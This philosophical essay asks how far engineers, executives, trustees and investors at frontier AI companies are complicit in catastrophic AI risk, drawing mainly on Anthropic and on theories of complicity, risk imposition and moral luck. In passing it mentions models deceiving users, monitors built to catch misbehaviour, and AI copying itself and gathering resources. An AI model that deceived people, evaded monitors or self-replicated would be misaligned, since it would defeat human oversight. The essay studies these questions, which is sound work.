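# Complicity and degrees of responsibility among engineers, executives and investors in frontier AI companies

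## The positions inside an AI company and the kinds of responsibility

Complicity is responsibility for taking part in or contributing to a wrong that another person or a group commits, as a getaway driver does in a robbery. The question of complicity now arises for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many people who work for, run or fund these companies say the technology risks a catastrophe on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People disagree about whether building such systems is wrong at all. Some insiders think careful developers make the outcome safer than it would otherwise be, while some critics think nobody should take part. Either way, a company acts only through people, and those people do very different things.

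Many people contribute to a frontier AI company's work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its initial public offering that November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An engineer there can truthfully say that the next model does not depend on one engineer alone. A shareholder can say the same about one shareholder's money, and nearly everyone else involved can say it about their own part. If a catastrophe followed, thousands of people would have contributed to it, and each could make a true statement that seems to excuse them.

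### Seven positions

Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because it had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares. Other frontier AI companies have much the same jobs but different voting rules.

Researchers who train new models do capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) breaks the building of a machine-learning system into stages. Staff define a task, collect data for it, and pick a type of model and a learning procedure. They then train the model many times with different settings, compare the results on a measure such as accuracy, and keep the best one. After release, another group may take over and monitor how the model behaves. A single researcher may handle a small part of one stage. That researcher can withhold skilled labour, as well as know-how that few colleagues may share.

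An alignment researcher tries to make models less dangerous, for example by testing whether a model deceives its users or by building monitors that catch misbehaviour. The same project may be both safety work and capabilities work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a reassuring test result can help get a model released. Alignment researchers can therefore withhold that reassurance as well as their labour.

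Support and product employees answer customers, design the app and sell subscriptions. This work doesn't directly make a model more powerful, but it helps bring in revenue, which helps pay for the next round of training. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A support employee can usually withhold little besides labour.

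The chief executive decides or approves which models the company trains, how long it tests them, when it releases them and how much it spends. Chief executives may write no code, but their refusal can stop a project that hundreds of others want to finish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also shares voting power with his co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, a special share gives a company of the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

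Board members typically hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest commitments. Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the directors and whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the trust in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Directors can withhold their consent from company decisions, and trustees can replace directors who consent too freely. The extent of the trust's power depends on details that outsiders seldom examine. Shortly before the share sale, a pseudonymous forum writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was empty, so the trust had chosen three of the six sitting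 directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

An early venture investor supplies money when a company has little revenue and few other backers, and usually gets preferred shares in return, a class of stock with extra rights. At Anthropic, before the share sale, those rights included electing one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to loops. The investor has already made their main contribution and cannot withhold money the company has spent, but they can still withhold further funding, their vote and the use of their name.

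People who save through an index fund may not know that they own shares in a particular company. An index fund buys the companies on a published list, and Anthropic will join one such list, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December 2026. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that products tracking this index hold more than $800 billion in assets. On those figures, someone with $10,000 in such a fund will own roughly $75 of Anthropic. The saver's opinion of the company doesn't affect the purchase, and *SpaceX Offers a Clue to What Anthropic's IPO Could Mean* (Mauck, 2026) points out that the fund may have to buy at whatever price the shares trade. When a fund buys on the exchange, the money normally goes to whoever is selling the shares, not to Anthropic. The saver slightly supports the share price and can withdraw that support by moving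 to another fund.

One person can hold several of these positions. Anthropic's staff own shares, and they could sell 10% of them on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Employees other than the co-founders can vote the class of stock Anthropic created for them only on limited matters, so a researcher can own shares worth a fortune and still have very little say in the company.

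### Four things that "responsible" can mean

A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), uses a laboratory accident to distinguish causing a harm from deserving blame for it. A scientist handling a glass tube of poison gets a fly in the eye, stumbles and breaks the tube, and colleagues die. The scientist is causally responsible, meaning only that the stumble was one of the events that led to the deaths. If the scientist had instead dropped the tube on purpose to kill the colleagues, the scientist would also deserve blame.

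The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, the ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and the freedom to choose. An executive meets all three if they read and understand a test report showing that a model gives real help to attackers, then release the model anyway because of a deadline. An engineer who repaired a fault in the training software two years earlier, with no idea what the model would be able to do, meets the causal condition and perhaps no other.

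Legal liability determines who must pay or face a penalty under the law of a particular place, and it can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy. Cooper and colleagues note that someone who did not directly cause a harm may still have to answer for it because of their wealth or position in a hierarchy. A company might owe damages for a mistake by one of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) even if all its staff took proper care. The law on such cases is unsettled. Franzen reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that agents could create liabilities insurance may not cover, and that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it.

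Duties to prevent harm concern the future, so a person can have one before anyone has done anything wrong. A trustee whose office includes watching for reckless decisions has such a duty from the first day. Some philosophers think many people share these duties. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, takes up the "social connection model" of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people share responsibility for an unjust process if their actions contribute to it or if they benefit from it. On a view like that, the index saver might have a duty to do something, perhaps write to the fund's manager, without deserving any blame.

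The main question here is whether a person in one of the seven positions would deserve blame, and how much. The other kinds of responsibility matter where they affect the answer. For instance, someone who neglected a duty to prevent a harm can deserve blame for doing nothing.

### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contribute a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term in 1980 to describe governments. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, he observed that so many officials shape a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual answers assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed asking separately what each official caused and chose.

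Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applied the same test to large organisations. On the ordinary view, a person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. Thompson loosens this for cases in which other people's actions would have been enough anyway, because otherwise everyone might escape responsibility. A person who passes this causal test is only a candidate for blame, and the degree of blame depends on how far they could have done otherwise, allowing for ignorance and pressure. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, an executive's failures may have contributed less to the disaster than the actions of the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, it can be right to name those failures among the most important causes.

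Thompson thinks that even if a thorough inquiry identifies every individual fault, together they may still seem small relative to the damage. Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people to oversee the organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if they fail to. As Thompson admits, this involves still more people, but their jobs are precisely defined. Anthropic's trust somewhat resembles this arrangement, at least on paper.

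The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem over to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, restate the four levels at which it operates:

- Software comes from institutions in which no one person answers for all the development decisions.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, and often build on code from outside.
- Programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable.
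- Hardware and software work together, so a fault may lie in either or in the connection between them.

Machine learning adds another layer of contributors, because developers often build on models that other teams have trained, and many people worked on each of those models.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine, is the standard case of harm to which many people contributed. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the causes as software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failures alone might have killed nobody. The two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame a single person.

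Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that people are too quick to claim that no individual is responsible. In later work they distinguish two situations that are both called "many hands". In a "responsibility void", people's combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Where responsibility is "fragmented", several people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. The Therac-25 case looks like fragmentation, as does the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed nearly 200 people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* traces the sinking to a crewman who slept while the doors were open, a colleague who failed to check them, and designers who left out the lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, but it is hard to know what each was responsible for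 and to what extent.

### The claim that learning machines leave nobody responsible

The problem of many hands is that there are too many candidates for blame, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn can leave no candidates at all. Matthias reasons that responsibility requires control, and that neither makers nor operators control a machine that keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a considerable sum. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings, so nobody could have predicted or prevented what it did. If so, Matthias concludes, it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

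*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the case of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control during the seizure but is still responsible, because they knew the risk and chose to take it. The same reasoning applies to people who deploy a machine knowing what kinds of accident it can cause. It does not cover harms that no one could have foreseen, where a gap in responsibility may remain. Frontier AI companies could hardly rely on that exception after a catastrophe, since many of their own people have warned of one.

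Matthias's argument is also narrower than its conclusion suggests. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without a proper warning. The responsibility gap, if there is one, concerns the machine's particular action. People still decided to build the machine, pay for it and put it to use, and complicity concerns those decisions.

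### Four factors that may change a person's share

Philosophers dispute whether complicity depends on contribution or shared purpose. On either view, two people who contribute equally may not deserve equal blame, and four factors might explain why. Authority may matter because someone who can order or halt a training run has more power over the result than someone who carries out the order. Knowledge may matter because a person who understands a danger, or should have looked into it, accepts that danger in a way an innocently ignorant person does not. Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work or supply the same money, may matter because refusing seems to achieve little if a substitute is waiting. A financial stake may matter because it gives a person a motive to play down the danger, and because profiting from a wrong may be objectionable in itself.

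## What makes someone complicit: contribution or shared purpose

Some philosophers hold that people are complicit in a wrong if they help bring it about. Others hold that joining in is enough, even if their part made no difference. The choice between these views matters at a frontier AI company because few people there make a difference alone, though nearly everyone takes part in the work.

### Kutz's argument for shared purpose

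The best-known argument that joining in is enough to make someone complicit comes from the philosopher Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000). Kutz begins with two assumptions that most people make about blame, and Pauer-Studer (2018) gives their names in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. The Individual Difference Principle holds that people are accountable for a harm only if their actions affected whether it happened. The Control Principle holds that they are accountable only for events they could control.

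Both assumptions work well enough when one person acts alone. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) uses a stabbing to show how they fail when people act together. Three attackers each stab a victim once. Any two of the wounds would have been fatal, but one alone would not. Each attacker can truthfully say that their own blow was not enough to kill, and that the victim would have died without it. If people were responsible only for the difference they each made alone, none of the three would be responsible for the murder they committed together.

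Kutz's own example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part. The city would have burned without any particular one of them, and no ordinary crew member controlled the raid. On the two assumptions, each airman could tell a survivor that he had done nothing to answer for. Kutz thinks this is plainly wrong. According to Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, he draws on testimony from participants who felt accountable because of an act they had performed together, not because of the difference each had made.

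On Kutz's account, a participatory intention ties each airman to the whole raid. This is the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. The condition is easy to meet, because people don't have to coordinate closely as long as their ideas of what they are doing overlap. If one friend buys cheese for a picnic and another buys wine, both are authors of the picnic, even though each is the sole author of their own purchase. Kutz concludes, in his Complicity Principle, that people who intentionally take part in a wrong that others do, or a harm that others cause, are accountable for what the group does together, whatever difference their own part made.

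The principle is more modest than it sounds. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a later chapter of the book, Kutz treats participation as satisfying only a "threshold condition", meaning that the participant is accountable in some form. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of group action, objected that the principle implies either that a single airman is to blame for the destruction of a city, which seems absurd, or merely that onlookers may reproach the airman, which is a very weak claim. The threshold reading avoids the absurd result, but how much blame each person deserves must then depend on something other than participation.

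### Contribution, actual or potential

A defender of causation can reply that an airman over Dresden played a causal part in burning the city, even if he made no difference to whether it burned, because his plane's bombs started some of the fires. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks Kutz gave up on causation too quickly. On Gardner's view, principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through someone else's wrong. Someone who pays a hitman helps to cause a death, but the hitman does the killing. Morality needs a separate category for accomplices because nobody can kill or torture simply by getting another person to do it.

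The view that complicity requires contributing to the wrong has trouble with help that the wrongdoer did not need. If someone lends a burglar tools that the burglar uses but could have got in without, the number of burglaries stays the same. Gardner replies that the tools helped with this burglary, so the lender contributed to it. The lender may point out that another burglary would have taken its place, but that can only serve as a justification, and only if the lender acted to prevent the other burglary. If the burglar never takes the tools out of the bag and draws no encouragement from having them, the lender has tried to help and failed. Gardner thinks this may still be wrong but isn't complicity.

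Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, rejects that last step. In a New Zealand case, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and went to stand lookout without telling them. The court found that he could not be an accomplice to the burglary because it was already over when he arrived. Kutz changes the facts so that the burglary is still under way and no warning from Larkin is needed. He argues that Larkin would then be an accomplice, despite having done nothing for the burglars, because his help might have mattered. Kutz was mainly concerned with the US government lawyers whose memoranda gave legal cover to the abuse of prisoners after 2001. He considers the lawyers morally tainted even though many of the abuses would probably have happened without their approval. The nearest equivalent in an AI company might be a safety report that reassures a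 board about a model it had already decided to release.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin also count a potential contribution, such as that of a back-up assassin who never has to fire. That narrows their dispute with Kutz, but they still disagree about what the accomplice must have in mind. Kutz thinks all cases of complicity share a mental state directed at the principal's action. Lepora and Goodin think it is enough to contribute knowingly to someone else's wrong, without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose or joining in a common action.

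They also sort people by how closely they are involved:

- **Co-principals** perform part of the wrong itself, usually by carrying out different jobs in a shared plan. A getaway driver who belongs to the gang is a co-principal on this scheme, although everyday speech would call the driver an accomplice.
- **Accomplices** contribute to a wrong that remains someone else's. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, who is complicit but blameless because the robbers forced the teller to do it.
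- **People merely associated with a wrong** overlook it, forgive it, or keep company with those who commit it. They become accomplices if this helps the wrong along, as when criminals offend again because they know a friend won't report them.

Whether AI company staff count as principals or accomplices depends on which wrong is in question. If the wrong is the company's decision to release a dangerous model, the people who planned and built the model look like co-principals. If a terrorist uses the model to make a weapon, the terrorist is the principal, and everyone at the company is at most an accomplice.

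### Knowledge, enlistment and professional role

Lawson keeps Kutz's idea that people can be accountable for what a group does, but drops the requirement that they intend to take part. Lawson makes this change because Kutz's principle does not cover motorists who contribute to climate change, since they do not set out to pollute together and no group aims to warm the planet. The revised principle holds people accountable when they knowingly contribute to a harmful outcome that results from everyone's contributions. Lawson sees some merit in including people who ought to have known, but leaves them out because it is hard to say how far people must educate themselves about the effects of what they do. Lawson also holds that participants remain blameworthy if their efforts have no effect, which is in tension with the revised principle because it is unclear how such people "contribute".

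Saba Bazargan-Forward, writing as Bazargan (2013), defends a participation view in the ethics of war. On this view, everyone who enlists on the unjust side of a war is liable to be killed because they are complicit participants, however little they contribute. Some philosophers base liability on contribution instead, but many soldiers contribute very little and many civilians contribute about as much, so that test either protects too many soldiers or exposes too many civilians. Whether someone may be killed to avert a threat is a different question from whether they deserve blame, and Bazargan's conclusion about killing does not apply to people with office jobs. The idea that joining matters in itself might still apply to them.

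Pauer-Studer looks at what people's jobs commit them to. One of Kutz's examples is Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory who does research, funded by the US Defense Department, on technology that is likely to be used in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense apart from the funder's purpose, and that she could not plausibly keep believing this excuse. Pauer-Studer thinks complicity should not depend on people's psychology, because some people believe such excuses without difficulty.

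Pauer-Studer instead starts from the fact that some roles have a defining standard, such as justice for a judge. If an institution makes a role's standard impossible to meet, the people who work there cannot coherently claim to hold that role, so they cannot use it to clear themselves of blame.

Pauer-Studer's main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge during the Second World War. Morgen prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings. He arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz and persuaded a court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He did not intend to further the genocide and was shocked to discover it. But he described himself as a judge upholding the law while serving in a court system that answered to Himmler, where justice could not be the aim. Pauer-Studer finds him complicit because his work did not fit that description and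 he never broke with the SS. Membership alone would not make someone complicit, since a member might be trying to subvert the organisation.

### The engineer who dreads the catastrophe

None of these works discusses frontier AI companies, so their theories have to be applied to those companies. Suppose a company wrongly releases a powerful model despite serious internal warnings, and the model causes a catastrophe. One engineer wrote part of the training code and wanted the model to be powerful, but dreaded what it might do.

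In the closest case in Kutz's book, an engineer at a company that makes land mines designs control modules and has reason to believe that some go into mines as well as consumer products. Kutz says the engineer is accountable even without intending the sale of the mines, let alone the civilian casualties, but less accountable than the vice-president in charge of sales. On Kutz's view, people who take part in an activity on purpose can therefore be accountable for harm they didn't want, or even dreaded.

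The comparison is imperfect, though, because a mine that maims someone has worked as designed, whereas everyone at the AI company hopes the model will never kill anybody. In that respect the catastrophe is more like climate change, which Kutz's principle excludes partly because it is nobody's goal. A defender of Kutz could reply that motorists have no joint project, while the company's staff do, and the catastrophe resulted from it. The defender could also say that the staff together deliberately released a model they knew to be dangerous. This second reply seems stronger, but it makes the engineer complicit first of all in taking a risk, and it succeeds only if taking that risk was wrong.

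Criminal law is similarly divided over whether people are complicit in crimes they knowingly helped but did not want. When Kutz wrote in 2007, English law could treat someone as an accomplice if they knew their acts would tend to help another person commit a crime. The dominant American rule required the crime to be their purpose. An engineer who knew that a customer would use a model for fraud, and regretted it, might have been an accomplice under the English rule but not under the American one.

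In the causal theories, the engineer's feelings don't affect whether the code helped. Because it did, Gardner can count the engineer as a contributor. Lepora and Goodin can too, since they don't require a shared purpose. But they do require knowledge, and the engineer knew only that a catastrophe might follow. Lawson's motorists know that emissions do harm, so Lawson's principle would also need extending to cover people who know only that harm is possible. With that extension, dread counts against the engineer, as evidence that they took the danger seriously and carried on. A colleague who never considered the danger might not count as complicit, which is an awkward result for a theory that looks only at what people actually knew.

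A workplace version of Bazargan's view would count the engineer as complicit for joining the project, whatever they felt about it. Pauer-Studer's test is harder to apply, because it was made for people who describe their work as something better than it is. An engineer who says "I build the most powerful models I can" isn't doing that, so there is no incoherence to expose. Pauer-Studer could reply that people endorse the standards of a practice by working within it, and that no subtler test is needed for an engineer who openly accepts the company's aims, since otherwise engineers could escape complicity by being candid.

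### The cook in the staff canteen

A theory of complicity broad enough to include a reluctant engineer may also include too many other people. The cook in the staff canteen works for the same company, feeds the people who train the model, and does so intentionally. If doing one's part is enough to make someone complicit, it is hard to see why the cook isn't complicit too.

Lawford-Smith argues that Kutz's principle spreads accountability too widely in another way. In one example, Manu knows that some workmates want to play rugby in a park, and clears a space for the game by shouting at picnickers, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. It seems fair to connect Manu to the game. But Kutz also holds participants accountable for what other members do in pursuit of the shared goal, so the workmates would have to answer for the spitting. At an AI company, the cook might then have to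 answer for a researcher who faked a test result to get a model released on time. Lawford-Smith notes that Kutz could avoid this by holding individuals accountable only for the group's act, and not for what other members do, though the cook would still share accountability for the release.

Kutz could reply that the cook counts as complicit but bears very little blame. He says something similar about a shipping clerk at the land-mine company, whose job is at the edge of its activity. He could also reply that the cook never joined in. Miriam's research makes no sense apart from the funder's purpose, but cooking lunch for 500 people is much the same job in a hospital or a bank, and the cook can intend only to feed people. The second reply is better, but it may excuse more people than Kutz would like. An accountant or a security guard could say the same, and so perhaps could many support employees.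 It also implies that two cooks doing the same work could differ in complicity if one had taken the job out of enthusiasm for the company's mission.

The causal theories don't clearly exclude the cook. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the cook's complicity depends partly on whether the meals contributed to the release, or could have. If free dinners keep researchers at their desks until ten, they probably did contribute, in a small and distant way. The cook would then be an accomplice if they knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to. If the meals made no such contribution, the cook worked near the wrongdoing but was not complicit in it. It would not help the cook that the researchers would otherwise have ordered pizza, because on Gardner's reasoning a contribution still counts when something else would have taken its place.

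Lawson accepts that the principle covers people with peripheral roles and tries to show that this is tolerable. Blame depends first on how closely a person's job commits them to the group's goal or its outcome, and only then on how much they did within that job. A vice-president who occasionally comes in to make decisions about selling mines is more to blame than a clerk who ships them twelve hours a day. Lawson adds that a clerk with a family to support and few other jobs available is almost certainly justified. The same would be true of most cooks, although a cook who could easily work elsewhere would have a weaker case.

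If everyone who enlists in an army is complicit, so is an enlisted cook. Applied to a company, Bazargan's view would seem to make a cook on the payroll complicit, but not one who makes the same meals for an outside caterer. Drawing the line at enlistment may be justified in an army, because enlisting puts a soldier under orders in a common fight. A canteen job involves no comparable commitment, so a defender of the view could deny that taking one counts as joining in the sense that makes someone complicit.

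The cook's case is easiest to explain on the role-based account. A cook's work aims at decent food, and nothing the company does with its models makes that impossible. The cook can rightly say "I'm just a cook," but Miriam can't defend herself by saying she is just a scientist.

### Where the choice of theory changes the verdict

If the release was wrong, the theories largely agree that the chief executive who ordered it and the senior researchers who planned and ran the training share responsibility for it. They meant to carry out the company's project, they knew of the danger, and their work helped. Hoping for the best is not enough to excuse them under any of the theories, and neither is the fact that the company could have managed without any one of them. The theories disagree about people who meet only some of the conditions of intent, knowledge and contribution.

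| Account | Canteen cook | Researcher whose method the company never used | Subscriber who knows of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Only if the cook means to further the company's project | Complicit | Not complicit |
| Gardner | Only if the meals helped | Not complicit, if the work had no effect | Only if the payment helped |
| Lepora and Goodin | If the cook knew, or should have known, that the meals could help | Complicit, if the method could have been used | Complicit, if the payment could help |
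| Lawson | Slightly, if the cook knows; probably justified | Complicit | Slightly |
| Bazargan | Only if taking the job is like enlisting | Complicit, if joining the project is like enlisting | Not complicit |
| Pauer-Studer | Not complicit | Depends on the role the researcher claims | Outside the theory, which concerns professional roles |

The researcher in the table is realistic, since companies try many methods and drop most of them. If two researchers work equally hard on rival methods, with the same knowledge and aim, and a manager picks one method, then on Gardner's view only the researcher whose method went into the model is complicit. This makes complicity partly a matter of luck. Gardner can answer that luck also separates murder from attempted murder, and that a failed attempt may still be wrong. Kutz treats the two researchers alike, but he has to hold the one whose method was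 dropped accountable for a catastrophe to which that person's work added nothing.

The theories disagree about whether a company's customers can be complicit. Lawford-Smith argues that people who buy sweatshop clothing can be complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account, even though they belong to no firm and don't mean to join in what the manufacturers do. Similar reasoning would apply to people who pay for an AI model knowing that their fees help fund a more dangerous one. Anyone who finds that implausible has a reason to prefer Kutz's or Bazargan's account, while anyone who thinks customers share responsibility for sweatshops has a reason to prefer a causal theory or Lawson's.

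Alignment researchers are the hardest case because many of them join to make the company less dangerous. Kutz would have to decide whether they are doing their part in the company's project or trying to restrain it, and some are surely doing both. If a researcher's reassuring test result helped get a model released, Gardner would count it as a contribution, but the researcher could try to justify it by arguing that they were acting to prevent a worse outcome. Lepora and Goodin would say something similar, since they allow that complicity can be the lesser evil. For Pauer-Studer, much would depend on whether bad test results can delay or stop a release. If they can, "I work on safety" is a coherent description of the job, but if the company releases its models regardless, the description fails even when the researcher is sincere.

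## Whether creating a risk is a wrong before any harm occurs

The verdicts so far assumed that a company wrongly released a dangerous model and that a catastrophe followed. No such catastrophe has happened, and complicity requires a wrong. If frontier AI companies are already doing something wrong on that scale, it is probably exposing everyone else to a risk. Some philosophers think that exposing people to a serious risk wrongs them even if they come to no harm. Others think it wrongs them only if they haven't agreed to the risk or don't get a fair benefit in return. On a third view, a risky act is wrong only if the harm occurs, so it would be too early to accuse anyone at these companies of complicity in a catastrophe.

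### Russian roulette and toast

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone playing Russian roulette on a person who is asleep. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so the sleeper suffers no injury or fear. Even so, a bystander could have used force to stop the player, the state could justly punish the player, and no amount of amusement could justify the game. Smith takes these as signs that the player infringed the sleeper's rights. A few philosophers go further and count exposure to risk itself as a harm, a view that Rowe criticises in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*.

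This is harder to turn into a rule because everyday acts also carry risks. Making toast has a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and neighbours surely have no right to stop it. Limiting people's rights to risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, would allow for such acts but faces two objections. Smith gives the example of a player who picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is 1 in 600,000, but playing this game for fun is still wrong. A threshold would also give people a reason to spread a risk over more people. Dumping a toxic chemical in a river might give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm, which is below the threshold, even though the chance of harming at least one of them is nearly two in three.

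David McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right, even the risk from making toast, and holds that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith objects that a right gives little protection if a wish for toast can outweigh it. Smith's own test is whether the harm would need a special explanation. A death from Russian roulette wouldn't need one, however many revolvers there were, but if someone died from making toast, people would look for faulty wiring or a gas leak.

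Smith doesn't discuss AI, but the test also applies to it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If a company built such a system without a plan and it killed people, the deaths would need no special explanation like the gas leak. Today's models are arguably closer to the toaster, because several safeguards would probably have to fail before a model caused a catastrophe.

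### Consent and fair benefit

People endanger one another whenever they drive, so a strict right not to be put at risk would let any resident forbid everyone else in town to drive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put one another at risk, and in exchange they are all allowed to drive.

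AI development fits this pattern badly. The public doesn't expose AI companies to any comparable danger in return. If AI caused human extinction, a farmer with no internet connection would die along with the shareholders, but the farmer has much less to gain if AI goes well. Defenders can answer that new medicines and cheaper goods would eventually reach the farmer too, though that depends on prices and policies that nobody has settled.

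In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the problem of consent with a taxi ride. A driver with a family in the back seat offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the family first, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has not asked the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger. Häggström concedes that the consent doctors seek from patients can't work here, because no large project would go ahead if everyone had a veto. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A statement signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025 sets a similar condition. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*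 (2025), it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

The companies can reply that elected governments know about their work and have let it continue. This is a weak form of consent, because governments also tolerate many things that their voters never approved.

### Two reckless drivers

Two people drive equally recklessly through a town. One hits and kills a pedestrian who steps into the road, while the other gets home without incident. Most people blame the first driver more, although neither driver controlled where the pedestrian was. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, in which people seem to deserve different moral judgements because of something outside their control.

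Some philosophers deny that we should judge the two drivers differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Michael Zimmerman holds that the driver who killed someone is responsible for more things, including a death, but that both drivers are responsible to the same degree. Enoch and Marmor also reject moral luck in *The case against moral luck* (2007). By contrast, Robert Hartman holds in *The Problem of Moral Luck* that luck can make a person more blameworthy.

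Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models after equally careless testing, and only one model causes mass deaths. On Zimmerman's view, the people who made the two decisions are equally to blame. On Hartman's view, those whose model caused the deaths are more to blame, but this doesn't show that the others are innocent, just as getting home safely doesn't show that a driver drove well. On either view, the fact that no harm has occurred yet is a weak defence.

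The absence of harm is a complete defence only if we judge actions purely by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If the owners don't reinforce it and the load happens to get across, this view implies that their decision was right, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. OpenAI has released GPT-5 since Häggström wrote, and no catastrophe followed. This is only weak evidence that the danger was small, because a release with a 10% chance of disaster would still avoid it nine times out of ten.

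Extinction also differs from a road death in that it would leave nobody to blame the people who caused it. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who pictured a human past "remembered by no one". Those responsible might still have deserved blame, but nobody could punish them or collect compensation. Henning Jensen thinks the two drivers are equally culpable, but that society should go easier on the lucky one, because everyone takes some risks, and should demand punishment or compensation from the one who does harm. That arrangement works only if someone survives the harm, so people who want to express blame for risking extinction have to do it beforehand.

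### The Trinity test

Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear explosion, the Manhattan Project's Trinity test of July 1945. Some of the project's physicists had earlier worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat that might fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. Three of them reported that ignition was very unlikely, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI wrote in its technical report that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Both the test and the release went ahead. The atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström says that those in charge of the test did not know this.

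The historical half of the comparison is shaky. The physicists' report dates from 1946, after the test, so its last sentence can't show what anyone thought on the day. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, had worked on the problem in 1942 and found ignition incredibly unlikely. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan recounts a 1991 interview in which Bethe said that by the time of the test he had been completely certain that ignition would not happen. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the reason given in the 1946 report is that heated air always loses more energy to radiation than the reactions would produce.

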